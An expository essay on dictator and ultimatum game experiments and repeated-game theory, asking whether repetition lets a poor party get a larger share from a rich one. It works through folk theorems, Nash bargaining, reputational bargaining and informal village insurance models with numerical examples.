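# One-shot and repeated dictator games: does repetition let a poor party obtain a larger share from a rich one?

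## The dictator game, and what it can mean to repeat it

The dictator game is an experiment in which one person divides a sum of money and another person receives whatever the first one leaves. Economists have used it since the 1980s to measure how much people give when nothing obliges them to. Suppose an experimenter hands the first player, the dictator, 100 coins. The dictator may pass any number of them to the second player, the recipient. If the dictator passes 30, the dictator keeps 70. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, call the name a bit of a misnomer because the recipient makes no decisions.

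In the usual version, the players meet only once, anonymously. But people who depend on someone richer mostly deal with the same giver many times. The question is whether a poor recipient gets more per round from a rich giver in a repeated game than in a single one, and if so, why and by how much.

Lehtinen (2024), in *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, traces the game to a 1986 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in which students split $20 with an anonymous fellow student. Unlike in the modern game, they had only two options: $10 each, or $18 for themselves and $2 for the other student. About 76% chose the even split. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, set what became the standard form, in which dictators and recipients sit in separate rooms and each dictator divides $5 or $10.

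The ultimatum game is the dictator game with a right of refusal. A proposer offers a division of the 100 coins, and if the responder refuses it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single coin, and a proposer who expected this would offer one. But Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, put the usual average offer at 40–50% of the sum. Responders almost always accept such offers and refuse most offers below 20%.

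### What dictators give when they play once

Most of the benchmark figures for the one-shot dictator game come from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 616 treatments from 129 papers. A treatment is one experiment run under one set of conditions. According to Lehtinen's summary, dictators gave away 28.35% of the sum on average, and the average gift was zero in only 6 treatments.

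Few dictators give 28 coins out of 100, though. About 36% give nothing, about 17% give exactly half, and 5.44% give everything. Most of the rest give less than half. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one re-check of Engel's work, in which Zhang and Ortmann (2014) found the results robust, with the important exception of Engel's treatment of games where the dictator may also take money from the recipient.

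Giving varies enough around that average that gifts in one laboratory are a poor guide to gifts in another. In the $10 games that Forsythe and colleagues ran, 79% of dictators gave something, and the most common gift was $3. Bolton and colleagues ran a $10 game at Penn State with six possible divisions, and about 56% of their dictators gave nothing. They suspected that the difference came from the written instructions, which can make the money seem more or less like the dictator's own property.

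How much dictators give also depends on who the recipient is. When the recipient was a charity or someone else the dictators had reason to think deserving, the share of dictators who kept everything fell from about 36% to below 20%, and the share who gave everything away rose from about 5% to above 20%. Umer and colleagues confirmed the increase in a 2022 meta-analysis. Giving also rose significantly when Brañas-Garza (2007) ended the instructions with the sentence "Note that he relies on you". "Deserving" is a loose category, and a charity differs from a poor stranger in more ways than need, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much more a recipient gets just for being poor.

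### Two ways of being rich

In most of these experiments the dictator is rich only in the sense of holding the 100 coins. Both players are typically students, and the dictator may well be the poorer of the two outside the game. An experiment can vary who holds the coins and who is wealthier outside the game independently.

Wealth inside the game affects giving. In Engel's data, dictators gave less when the recipient also started with some money. They also gave less when they had earned the sum they were dividing. Giving therefore depends partly on who holds the money and partly on whether the holder feels entitled to it.

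There is less evidence on wealth outside the game, because few experimenters recruit rich people (some have recruited millionaires, discussed later with the experiments on refusal). More often, researchers change the size of the sum relative to the players' income. Forsythe and colleagues doubled it from $5 to $10 and saw no effect on the proportion given, but neither amount means much to an American student. Leibbrandt and colleagues (2015) tested a much wider range of sums in villages in Bangladesh. Dictators gave 25% when dividing about one day's average wage, but only 3.7% when dividing about five months' average income. The second gift was still worth far more, at several days' wages compared with a quarter of a day's. A recipient can therefore get a smaller share but a larger sum, so anyone claiming that a recipient "obtained more" has to specify which they mean.

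### What "repeating the game" covers

Experimenters can repeat the dictator game in quite different ways. The first difference is whom a player meets. Under partner matching, a player faces the same person in every round. Under stranger matching, the experimenter assigns a new person each time. Güth and Kocher describe stranger matching as the usual method in studies of learning because it lets people gain experience of a game without giving them a reason to build a reputation. It is a good way to find out how practice affects giving, but it cannot show how a lasting relationship affects it.

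In a repeated dictator game, roles may stay fixed or change between rounds. If they stay fixed, the poor player is the recipient in every round. If they change, the recipient in one round can be the dictator in a later one. *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 coins and two rounds in which each participant divided the money once and watched once. When roles change and the players learn what the other one gave, a gift can earn a return and a selfish division can lead to a smaller share later.

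An experimenter can pay for every round of a repeated dictator game or for only one drawn at random, and this choice affects how to interpret what a dictator gives in a single round. Bolton and colleagues compared a single $10 game with a session of ten $1 games, each against a different recipient, and paid for all ten. The total that dictators gave did not differ significantly between the two, although groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Bolton and colleagues concluded that dictators decide how much to give based on the money available in the whole session, and then distribute it among the recipients. Of the 25 dictators who played ten games, 13 gave different amounts to different recipients, in most cases with no visible pattern. A single round may therefore misrepresent a dictator's generosity, since one who gives nothing in round six may have given that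 round's share away in round two. If only one randomly drawn round is paid, gifts from different rounds do not add up in this way, although a dictator may still feel that an earlier gift excuses a later refusal to give.

Some experimenters announce a fixed number of rounds, so the players know when the game will end. Others let chance decide after each round whether there will be another. In theory, the difference matters a great deal, for reasons explained below.

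Finally, designs differ in what the recipient can do within or between rounds. In the strict dictator game the recipient can do nothing, however many rounds there are. Other designs let the recipient refuse a division, give something back, leave for another partner or merely express displeasure. Güth and Kocher point out that when many dictator experiments drop the recipient's right of refusal, they remove both the power to punish the giver and the chance to tell the giver anything. They would rather compare the ultimatum game with what Bolton and Zwick named the impunity game, in which the recipient can turn down a gift and the giver hears about it but keeps the rest of the money regardless. Without such a comparison, an experimenter who finds that recipients do better with a right of refusal cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the threat of punishment and how much from being heard.

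### Receiving more and extracting more

A recipient almost always gets more money from ten rounds of a game than from one, because there is ten times as much to divide. The useful comparison is therefore the average share per round. Repetition gets the recipient a larger share if that average is higher than the share the same people give in a one-shot game.

"The same people" is an important condition because average gifts differ widely between groups. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, includes 144 observations of the dictator game, with average gifts ranging from 6.3% to 47%. An average gift of 40% in a repeated game would therefore be striking in one group and ordinary in another.

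When both players can give, the net flow measures how much the poor player gains. It is what the rich player gives minus what the poor player gives back, averaged over the rounds. Suppose a rich player gives a poor one 28 coins in a one-shot game, while in a repeated game the rich player gives 45 coins a round and the poor player gives 25 back. The rich player's average gift is more than half as large again in the repeated game, but the poor player gains only 20 coins a round, 8 fewer than in the one-shot game.

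A recipient can also receive more without doing anything to cause it, as when the dictator learns in round three that the recipient is ill and doubles the gift. The recipient *extracts* more only if something they do, or could do, causes the increase. Being able to act is enough. Most responders who get 45 coins in an ultimatum game never refuse an offer, but the proposer may have offered 45 because the responder could refuse.

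The one-shot games indicate the rough size of this effect. *Social preferences across different populations* reports an average offer of 41.5% in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game. The difference, about 16 coins in 100, is an estimate of what the paper calls the "strategic gift", the extra amount a proposer offers to avoid a refusal. The estimate is approximate because the averages come from different sets of experiments. Forsythe and colleagues ran both games themselves and also found that outcomes differed significantly between them when the players were paid. They concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers.

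The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers varies by country. In the meta-analysis, the predicted offers for the most economically developed country in the data are 38.3% in the ultimatum game and 20.6% in the dictator game. For the least developed country they are 42.5% and 36.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so the responder's right to refuse seems to add little there. A high offer to someone who can refuse is therefore weak evidence of extraction until we know what the same proposer gives to someone who cannot.

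### Equilibrium, minmax payoff and continuation probability

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose two players who care only about money play an ultimatum game over 100 coins. If the responder plans to refuse anything under 40 and the proposer offers exactly 40, their strategies are an equilibrium. A lower offer would bring the proposer nothing, a higher one would leave the proposer with fewer coins, and the responder would gain nothing by refusing 40. Güth and Kocher show that any division can be an equilibrium in this way.

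That equilibrium relies on a threat that a responder who cared only about money would not carry out. If the proposer offered 10 coins after all, refusing would leave the responder with nothing, so the responder would accept. Theorists therefore often require an equilibrium to be subgame-perfect, which means that no player gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out. In the ultimatum game, the responder then gets at most one coin.

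A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the dictator game, the recipient's minmax payoff is 0, because the dictator can keep everything, and the dictator's is 100, because the recipient can't prevent this. In the ultimatum game, the responder's is still 0, because the proposer can offer 0, but the proposer's drops from 100 to 0, because the responder can refuse every offer. The right to refuse therefore leaves the poor player's minmax payoff unchanged and lowers the rich player's, so any bargaining power it gives the poor player must come from how much the rich player can lose.

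The continuation probability, written δ, is the chance that a pair plays another round after the current one. An experimenter can produce a δ of 0.9 by rolling a ten-sided die after every round and stopping when it shows a 1. The pair then plays 10 rounds on average, compared with 2 when δ is 0.5. In the theory, δ is also the weight players put on future payoffs, so a high δ can represent either a long relationship or patient players.

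δ matters because it determines how much a player stands to lose. Suppose an arrangement with a poor player is worth 20 coins a round to a rich one, and the poor player will end it if the rich player behaves badly this round. The rich player would then lose an expected 20 × δ/(1 − δ) coins. At a δ of 0.9 that is 180 coins, which gives the rich player good reason to behave well. At 0.5 it is only 20 coins.

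When everyone knows which round is the last, players who care only about money play that round as a one-shot game, because it has no later rounds to affect. If the one-shot game has a single equilibrium, nothing done in the round before can change what happens in the last one, so they play that earlier round as a one-shot game too, and so on back to the first. People do not reason all the way back. Güth and Kocher note that in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, participants cooperate even when they know how many rounds there will be, and their cooperation breaks down towards the end.

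## What theory says when the recipient can do nothing, or can only refuse

Suppose a dictator who cares only about money divides 100 coins with the same recipient in every round, and the recipient never gets a move. In every equilibrium, the recipient gets nothing, however many rounds there are.

Suppose the dictator plans to give g₁ coins in the first round, g₂ in the second, and so on. With future payoffs weighted by δ, the plan is worth (100 − g₁) + δ(100 − g₂) + δ²(100 − g₃) + … to the dictator. Keeping everything is worth 100 + 100δ + 100δ² + …, which is better by g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …. This difference is positive if the plan contains even one gift. The recipient has no moves, so they cannot punish the dictator for switching to keeping everything. Therefore, no plan with a gift in it can be part of an equilibrium.

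This argument holds for ten rounds, a random number or an endless series, because it does not require a last round. It also holds however patient the players are. Even equilibria that rest on empty threats leave the recipient with zero, since the recipient cannot make any threats.

The same result follows from minmax payoffs. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) points out that no equilibrium can give a player less on average than their minmax payoff, whether or not the game is repeated. The dictator's minmax payoff is all 100 coins available each round, which leaves nothing for the recipient.

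### Why the folk theorem does not help the recipient

Repetition can greatly change the outcome of other games. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 5 a round if both stay loyal and 0 if both betray, while a player who betrays a loyal partner earns 10. Both betray if they play only once, but if the game never ends, they can both plan to stay loyal until someone betrays and then betray forever. Under that plan, a player who betrays gains an extra 5 now and loses 5 in every later round, so staying loyal is worthwhile once δ reaches 0.5.

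The folk theorem generalises this example. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that any feasible pair of average payoffs can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than their minmax payoff. No pair of payoffs in the dictator game meets that condition, because the dictator can always keep all 100 coins and would have to get more than that. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call the theorem "trivially true" when no payoffs qualify. A patient prisoner stays loyal because the other prisoner can retaliate, but the recipient in a dictator game has no way to retaliate.

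### Adding a right of refusal

If the recipient can refuse, the game becomes a repeated ultimatum game, in which both players' minmax payoffs are 0. Every division that leaves each player at least one coin then satisfies the condition of the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem assumes that players move simultaneously, but here the recipient sees the offer before answering, so it is worth checking directly that the recipient would carry out a threat to refuse.

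Suppose the responder refuses anything below x coins and the proposer offers exactly x. If the responder ever accepts less, both players take this as a sign of weakness. From then on, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts any offer.

Now let the proposer try an offer of y, which is less than x. A responder who accepts gets y coins now and nothing afterwards. A responder who refuses gets nothing now and x in every later round, which is worth δx + δ²x + δ³x + …, or δx/(1 − δ). Refusing therefore pays if

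δx/(1 − δ) ≥ y.

The most tempting offers are those just below x. If δ is at least 1/2, δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1 and the responder is better off refusing even those. Lower offers take less patience to refuse, because the condition is equivalent to δ ≥ y/(x + y). For example, a responder holding out for 40 coins will refuse 10 if δ is at least 0.2.

The proposer has no reason to depart from x either. A lower offer would be refused, leaving the proposer with no money that round, and a higher one would give away coins unnecessarily. This is true however impatient the proposer is, so the threat depends on the responder's patience, not the proposer's. It also depends on the responder having something to lose by giving in. If accepting 10 coins today had no effect on tomorrow's offer, the responder would accept them.

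The punishment for accepting too little can be temporary. When δ is 0.9, it is enough for the responder to get nothing for two rounds before offers return to x. If x is 40, a responder who accepts 39 coins would lose 36 + 32.4 = 68.4 coins in present value over those two rounds.

But the calculation doesn't determine x. The players can sustain 40 coins for the poor player this way, but also 90 or 5. If both expect 5, a responder who refuses it hoping for more loses 5 coins and faces the same offer in the next round. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game, because almost any behaviour does. With the right of refusal, a poor player can get a large share, but the theory so far gives no reason to expect this.

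### When the players know which round is the last

The backward reasoning from a known last round also applies to threats. Rasmusen's example is a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of 20 towns in turn. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market, so a threat to fight is not credible in the last town and therefore not in any earlier one. A responder in a 20-round ultimatum game seems to be in the same position.

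An uncertain ending does not always remove the problem. If the game has the same chance of stopping after every round, the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same and the reasoning has no last round to start from. But if the game may stop at any time and must stop by round 20, the longest possible future shrinks with each round, and Rasmusen notes that such a game behaves like one of fixed length.

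Some games of fixed length nevertheless allow nearly all the average payoffs that endless ones do. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough game has equilibria with average payoffs close to any feasible pair above the minmax payoffs. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains why. When a player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-shot game, the others can promise to end with the better equilibrium if that player behaves well and threaten to end with the worse one otherwise. The number of closing rounds needed does not grow with the length of the game, so in a long game those rounds hardly affect the average.

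Benoit and Krishna required every player to have two different one-shot equilibrium payoffs. Smith showed that it is enough to start with one such player, if the prospect of the higher or lower payoff can make that player act in ways that give the next player two different payoffs, and so on. He also proved that any player this process never reaches gets exactly their one-shot equilibrium payoff, however long the game. The process cannot start in the dictator game, because its only equilibrium gives the dictator 100 and the recipient 0, so both players keep those payoffs.

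When the players can only divide whole coins, the one-shot ultimatum game has two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. In the other, the responder would refuse an offer of nothing, since they lose no money by refusing, so the proposer offers one coin.

That single coin can support much larger demands in earlier rounds. Suppose the responder gets the final coin after refusing a low offer in the second-to-last round, but loses it after accepting a low offer. Refusing an offer of one coin is then no worse than accepting it, so the responder can hold out for two. The responder now stands to get three coins over the last two rounds, and by the same reasoning can hold out for four in the round before them. The demand doubles with each earlier round, so a responder with seven rounds left to play can hold out for 64 coins.

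The construction is fragile because it depends on how the responder breaks ties. A responder who always accepts when refusing would bring no more money gets nothing in the last round, and therefore nothing in any earlier round. For self-interested players who know when the game will end, theory allows the poor player either a large share or none at all, depending on whether the responder insists on a single coin.

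### What poverty does to the threat

So far "poor" has only meant lacking control of the coins. A responder who is also poor outside the game gains more from the first few coins than from later ones. Economists represent this with a utility function u that rises less with each extra coin. Suppose the responder spends each round's coins before the next round begins, and that u(0) is zero. Refusing an offer of y is then worthwhile if δu(x)/(1 − δ) ≥ u(y).

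Since y is less than x, u(y) is less than u(x), and a δ of 1/2 is still enough. The curvature of u doesn't change that threshold because the responder applies the same utility function to today's coins and tomorrow's, but it makes very low offers harder to refuse. If the responder has 10 coins to live on each round and utility is logarithmic, refusing 10 coins to keep getting 40 requires a δ of about 0.30 instead of 0.20.

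Impatience is more damaging. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round, but the responder has rent due and gives next round's coins only half the weight of today's. The responder's δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and δ/(1 − δ) is about 0.82. A responder who is holding out for 40 coins will refuse 32 but accept 33, even if it means getting nothing afterwards, so the proposer will offer 33 once and then stop. Asking for less does not help, because the proposer can undercut a demand for 20 in the same way. Poverty weakens the threat to refuse to the extent that it makes the responder discount the future.

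### Nash's bargaining solution

Theorists need a further principle to predict which of the many possible divisions two people will settle on. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed one that does not depend on who makes offers or when. He assumed that the bargainers do not settle for an agreement if another would be better for both, and that they end up equally well off if their positions are identical. He also assumed that removing options they would not have chosen, or changing the units of either person's utility, does not affect the agreement. He showed that the only rule that satisfies these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's utility gains over having no agreement.

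If both people value every coin equally, the rule divides 100 coins into 50 and 50. Now let the poor party have 10 coins and logarithmic utility while the rich party still values every coin equally. If the poor party receives s coins, the product is

(100 − s) × ln((10 + s)/10).

The product is largest when s is about 34. The even split is no longer the solution because moving one coin from the poor party to the rich one, starting from 50 each, increases the product. It raises the rich party's gain by 2% and lowers the poor party's by only about 0.9%. At 34 coins the two percentages are equal. The poor party's share is smaller the poorer it is, falling from about 45 coins if it starts with 100 to about 23 if it starts with 1.

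In this model the poor party gets less because it is more afraid of ending up with nothing. Bargaining theorists widely accept that the more risk-averse party does worse, but *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that this does not always hold. Under Nash's rule, the outcome depends on each party's aversion to gambles that could end in a breakdown of the talks or in something nearly as bad. A party can be more cautious about every other kind of gamble and still be the tougher bargainer. This hardly helps the poor party in the example, because what it fears is ending up with nothing.

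Risk aversion can even help a player when the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that a more risk-averse player gets better terms if an agreement might leave one of the players worse off than having no agreement. A tenant farmer negotiating over a crop that might fail could be in that position, but the recipient of a fixed number of coins is not. Osborne found another exception in a model where each side waits for the other to give way. In that model, greater risk aversion on one side can leave the opponent worse off.

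Nash also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences completely. That leaves out bluffing, which might be much of the reason to refuse an offer in an early round.

### A reputation for stubbornness

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, dropped the assumption that players are sure what kind of opponent they face. Suppose a proposer thinks there is a small chance that the responder is obstinate and will refuse anything below 40 coins, whatever it costs. A responder who accepts 10 in the first round reveals that they are not obstinate, so even an ordinary responder has a reason to refuse low offers early on and keep the proposer unsure. This is true even when everyone knows which round is the last, so the reasoning that undermined the chain store's threats no longer holds.

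This explains how a threat can be credible in a game of fixed length, but it does not alone predict the division. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can obtain any payoffs the folk theorem allows by choosing which kind of irrationality the players suspect, however small its probability. For example, the responder gains if suspected of insisting on 40 coins, while the proposer gains if suspected of never giving more than 5.

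Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, obtained a sharper prediction by letting each side suspect the other of obstinacy. Two people must divide a single sum, and either may be obstinate, demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. Ordinary players pretend to be obstinate and wait for the other to concede. In the only equilibrium, each side concedes at a steady rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

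*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of this research, gives formulas for working out who wins. Suppose a rich party demands 70 coins out of 100 and a poor party demands 50, each with a 1% chance of being obstinate. Both discount the future at 10% a month. The rich party would get 50 coins by conceding, so each month of waiting costs it 10% of 50, or 5 coins, in the hope of getting 20 more. For it to be indifferent between waiting and conceding, the poor party must concede at a rate of 5/20, or 25% a month. The poor party would get only 30 coins by conceding, so waiting costs it 3 coins a month, and the rich party must concede at a rate of 3/20, or 15% a month.

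The longer a player holds out, the more obstinate they look, and this happens faster when an ordinary player would have conceded at a higher rate. Suspicion that the poor party is obstinate would grow from 1% to certainty in about 18 months, and the same suspicion about the rich party in about 31. In equilibrium both must reach certainty at the same moment, so the rich party makes up the difference by conceding at the very start with a probability of about 84%. The poor party's expected payoff is about 47 coins.

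If the poor party discounts the future at 20% a month instead, the result reverses. The rich party's rate of concession doubles to 30%, so the rich party would reach certainty first, after about 15 months. The poor party concedes at the start with a probability of about 54% and expects only 30 coins.

A player is stronger if they are more patient, demand less or seem more likely to be obstinate. In the second case, raising the chance that the poor party is obstinate from 1% to 10% would halve the time they need, to about 9 months, and make them the stronger side again. A poor party known for stubbornness can therefore beat a more patient rich one, but it takes a large difference in reputation to make up for a moderate difference in patience.

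When both sides are very unlikely to be obstinate, but each may suspect the other of holding out for any of many different demands, the division depends only on patience. Each party's share is the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so someone twice as impatient as their opponent gets a third. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a result by Roger Myerson for the case where only one side might be obstinate. If both players are patient, the one who might be committed to some share gets almost all of that share, even if they are the less patient of the two. A poor party would therefore do best if it might be obstinate and the rich one were known not to be.

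Abreu and Gul's players divide one sum once, whereas players in a repeated ultimatum game divide 100 new coins in each round. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a closer model, by Dilip Abreu and David Pearce, in which players earn money in every round while offering each other binding contracts for future rounds. As obstinacy becomes very unlikely, their payoffs approach a version of Nash's solution in which the players also choose how to treat each other until they agree. That result depends on obstinate players truthfully announcing at the start how they will behave. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015, *Bargaining and reputation*) ran laboratory experiments on Abreu and Gul's model and found that participants did imitate obstinate players.

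### A dictator who cares about totals

Many real dictators give something to recipients who can do nothing, so they cannot care only about their own money. The earlier proof still applies when an altruistic dictator faces a passive recipient. The dictator has a preferred amount to give and can give it whatever happens, so in equilibrium the recipient gets exactly that amount.

The effect of repetition on giving depends on whether the dictator's altruism applies to each round or to the final totals. A dictator who treats each round as a separate decision and likes to give 30 coins out of 100 will give 30 every time, so the recipient's average share is the same as in a one-shot game. A dictator who cares about how much each player has at the end will choose a total to give and may give it in any round.

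That total need not grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose three dictators would each give 30 coins out of 100 in a single round, and now play ten rounds with 1,000 coins in total. The first wants the recipient to go home with 30 coins, so still gives 30, an average of 3 a round. The second thinks 30% is the right share and gives 300. The third wants to keep only 70 coins and gives 930. An experimenter could not tell these dictators apart from a one-shot game, yet repetition cuts the recipient's average share from 30% to 3% with the first and raises it to 93% with the third.

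The villagers in Bangladesh, who gave more money but a smaller share when the sum was larger, fall between the first two of these types. If dictators treat ten rounds as one large sum and behave as those villagers did, a passive recipient should get more money in total from a repeated game than from a one-shot game, but a smaller average share per round. The recipient could raise the total only by changing what the dictator wants to give, for instance by being in greater need in a later round.

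## What theory says when favours can be returned or need can be increased

A rich person who cares only about money will give to a poor one if the gift is likely to bring something of value in return later, so the poor person must have something to offer, such as a favour or money after a lucky round. If the rich person is altruistic, the poor one can also get more by entering the next round in greater need.

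### Two people who take turns at being lucky

In villages without banks or insurers, a family with a good harvest often helps a neighbour whose crop has failed, and expects the same when its own fails. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, modelled this as a repeated game between two self-interested households. They worked out the best arrangement the households can sustain when nobody can enforce a promise.

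Suppose that each round, two people receive 70 coins each, and a coin toss decides which of them wins another 200. They spend everything before the next round, and both have logarithmic utility. The winner has 270 coins and the loser 70, so if the winner gives 100, both have 170. *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) used these incomes in the laboratory.

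A winner who keeps everything is better off today. The other player can respond by never giving again, and Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, point out that this is the most severe punishment that players would really carry out. If the winner is supposed to give t coins, the winner will do so only if

δ/(1 − δ) × ½[u(70 + t) − u(70) + u(270 − t) − u(270)] ≥ u(270) − u(270 − t).

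The right-hand side is what the winner loses today by giving. The left-hand side is the value of staying in the arrangement, in which the winner will sometimes receive t coins after a bad round and sometimes give t coins after a good one. Economists call this condition the self-enforcement constraint, and a transfer that meets it is self-enforcing.

For equal sharing, t is 100. Giving this amount lowers the winner's utility by ln(270/170), or about 0.46 units, while the arrangement adds about 0.21 units in each later round. Later rounds must therefore together carry about 2.2 times the weight of the current one, which requires a δ of about 0.69. Less patient players can still share, but less equally. At a δ of 0.6, the winner can be relied on to give about 68 coins.

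Greater fear of bad rounds makes sharing easier. If the players' utility were −1/c, where c is the number of coins they have to spend, equal sharing would need a δ of only 0.41. Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, proved that this effect of greater fear holds generally for two identical people whose combined income never changes.

Sharing is still not guaranteed, because giving nothing is always an equilibrium too. If each player expects the other to give nothing, neither has a reason to start. Under equal sharing, the winner gives away half the prize, but the net transfer between the players averages zero.

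### When one of the two is poorer

Now let one party have a fixed income of 120 coins a round and the other 20, with the same prize of 200. Including the prize, the rich party averages 220 coins a round and the poor one 120. Suppose δ is 0.9, and consider only agreements that give each party a constant income.

The rich party is most tempted to leave just after winning, when it has 320 coins. If it leaves, it keeps them all and has either 320 or 120 in each later round. With logarithmic utility, leaving is as good as having 206 coins every round. It will therefore stay only if it gets at least 206 of the 340 coins available each round, which leaves at most 134 for the poor party.

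At 134, the poor party receives 114 coins when the rich party wins and gives 86 when it wins. The rich party's gift is more than half the prize, but the net flow to the poor party averages only 14 coins a round, or 7% of the prize. More patience would add little, because the rich party will not accept less than 196 coins however close δ is to 1, so the poor party can never get more than 144.

The poor party can also do much worse. It is so afraid of having only 20 coins that it would stay in the arrangement for a steady income of 75 coins a round. It would then give 145 coins when it won and receive 55 when it lost, for an average net transfer of 45 coins a round to the rich party. Any constant income between 75 and 134 coins is self-enforcing. Nash's bargaining solution, applied to the two parties' average utility per round, would give the poor party about 103 coins, so it would pay the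 rich party 17 coins a round for insurance.

*Informal Insurance and Income Inequality* (Laczó, 2008) describes Marcel Fafchamps's analysis of how what economists call patronage emerges in polarised societies. The rich insure the poor and on average receive more than they give. Repetition therefore moves money from poor to rich, but the poor are still better off because they receive large gifts when they need them.

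Genicot predicted that inequality of this kind would increase sharing. If one party becomes richer and the other poorer, while their total income and the size of the prize stay the same, they can sustain larger transfers for a wide range of utility functions. Bad rounds now hurt the poorer party more, so it values the arrangement more, and this outweighs the richer party's loss of interest. In the example, keeping incomes constant requires a δ of 0.69 when the fixed incomes are equal, but only about 0.62 when they are 120 and 20.

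The terms are worse for the poor party, though. At a δ of 0.62, the only constant incomes both sides will accept are about 236 coins for the rich party and 104 for the poor one, 16 coins less than the poor party's average. Inequality makes sharing easier partly because the poor party will give up more of its average income for it.

Laczó criticises Genicot's analysis for considering only agreements that ignore the past, since agreements that take it into account can often do better. This matters little in this example because, as Charness and Genicot show, when exactly one of two people wins the prize each round and they cannot share fully, the best agreement settles into fixed transfers once both have won. A more serious problem is that Charness and Genicot's own participants shared less when their fixed incomes were unequal, contrary to the prediction. UC Davis' *Inequality Impacts Risk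 Sharing and Insurance Demand* reports a similar result from a later experimental game.

Genicot held total income constant, whereas Laczó raised only the rich party's income and found that this could leave the poor party worse off. A richer party is hurt less by losing the prize, so it values the arrangement less. If the rich party's fixed income in the example rises from 120 coins to 1,000, the most the poor party can get falls from 134 coins to about 115. That is less than its average income of 120, so it would be paying for its insurance even on the best possible terms.

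### A poor party that is never lucky

The poor party's gains also depend on how often it wins. The most it can gain over its own average income falls from 14 coins a round to about 7 if it wins only one round in ten, and to zero if it never wins.

In that case the rich party has 320 coins in every round and the poor party has 20. The rich party has no bad rounds to insure against, so it will give coins only if it expects at least as many back, after discounting. The poor party will return coins only if it expects at least as many in future. Both conditions can hold only if the expected net flow of coins from every round onwards is zero. If it is zero from this round onwards and also from the next round onwards, it must be zero in this round, so the rich party gives nothing, as in the strict dictator game.

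The result changes if the rich party's income varies for some other reason. A poor party with a steady 20 coins could then lend some of them in the rich party's bad rounds, and a patient rich party would pay for this in good rounds, but the poor party has too few coins to lend many.

### Gifts that are partly loans

In the examples so far, exactly one player wins each round. Real households often have good or bad years together, and Ligon and colleagues showed that a gift can then be partly a loan. In their example, two households each have a 10% chance of losing half their income in any year. When one suffers a loss, the other helps. If the households are too impatient to insure each other fully, the one that received help repays some of it in years when both have normal incomes.

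This resembles a loan, except that the next loss cancels the debt. If the household that is still repaying suffers another loss, it receives as much help as before, and the repayments start again. If the other household suffers the loss, the debtor becomes the lender. An ordinary debt would make this harder, because a household that still owed money would expect little in return for helping. Coate and Ravallion's agreements did not depend on the past, so they could not include such repayments. Narayana Kocherlakota had allowed agreements to depend on the past in 1996, but did not fully work out what the best ones look like.

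Ligon and colleagues compared these models with survey data collected between 1975 and 1984 in three villages in southern India. In all three, models with a self-enforcement constraint predicted households' consumption better than a model of full insurance. The version with memory did better than the version without in two villages, although in one of them it required an implausibly low δ. The version with memory also predicted more insurance than the households actually had. The data support the idea that the temptation to walk away limits how much neighbours help each other, but they do not show whether poor households gain or lose money on balance.

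### A relationship as collateral

Friends and relatives usually stand to lose more than future insurance. Markus Möbius and Adam Szeidl modelled a relationship as collateral, which a borrower loses by failing to repay. In *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks* (2007), Leider, Möbius and colleagues adapted the idea to the dictator game.

In this version, the giver makes a gift and then may ask for a favour in return, worth up to what the gift cost. The receiver can grant the request in full or refuse. If the receiver refuses, the relationship ends and both lose its value, V. A selfish receiver therefore grants any request up to V and refuses anything larger. Knowing this, the giver will not ask for more than V.

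Suppose V is 20 coins, the giver is selfish, and the experimenter triples every coin the giver passes on. The giver can pass 20 coins, so the receiver gets 60, and then ask for 20 back. The receiver keeps 40 coins, and the giver neither gains nor loses. Leider and colleagues therefore had to assume that a giver who is indifferent between two gifts chooses the one that is better for the receiver. In real life the two might share the 40 coins.

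If the experimenter does not multiply the coins, a gift of 20 followed by a repayment of 20 leaves both players where they started. The giver may give more, but the net transfer does not change. If the experimenter halves the coins, the receiver gets 10 and has to repay 20, and so loses 10 overall. The prospect of repayment therefore makes the receiver better off only when a gift is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. Leider and colleagues call such giving "efficient".

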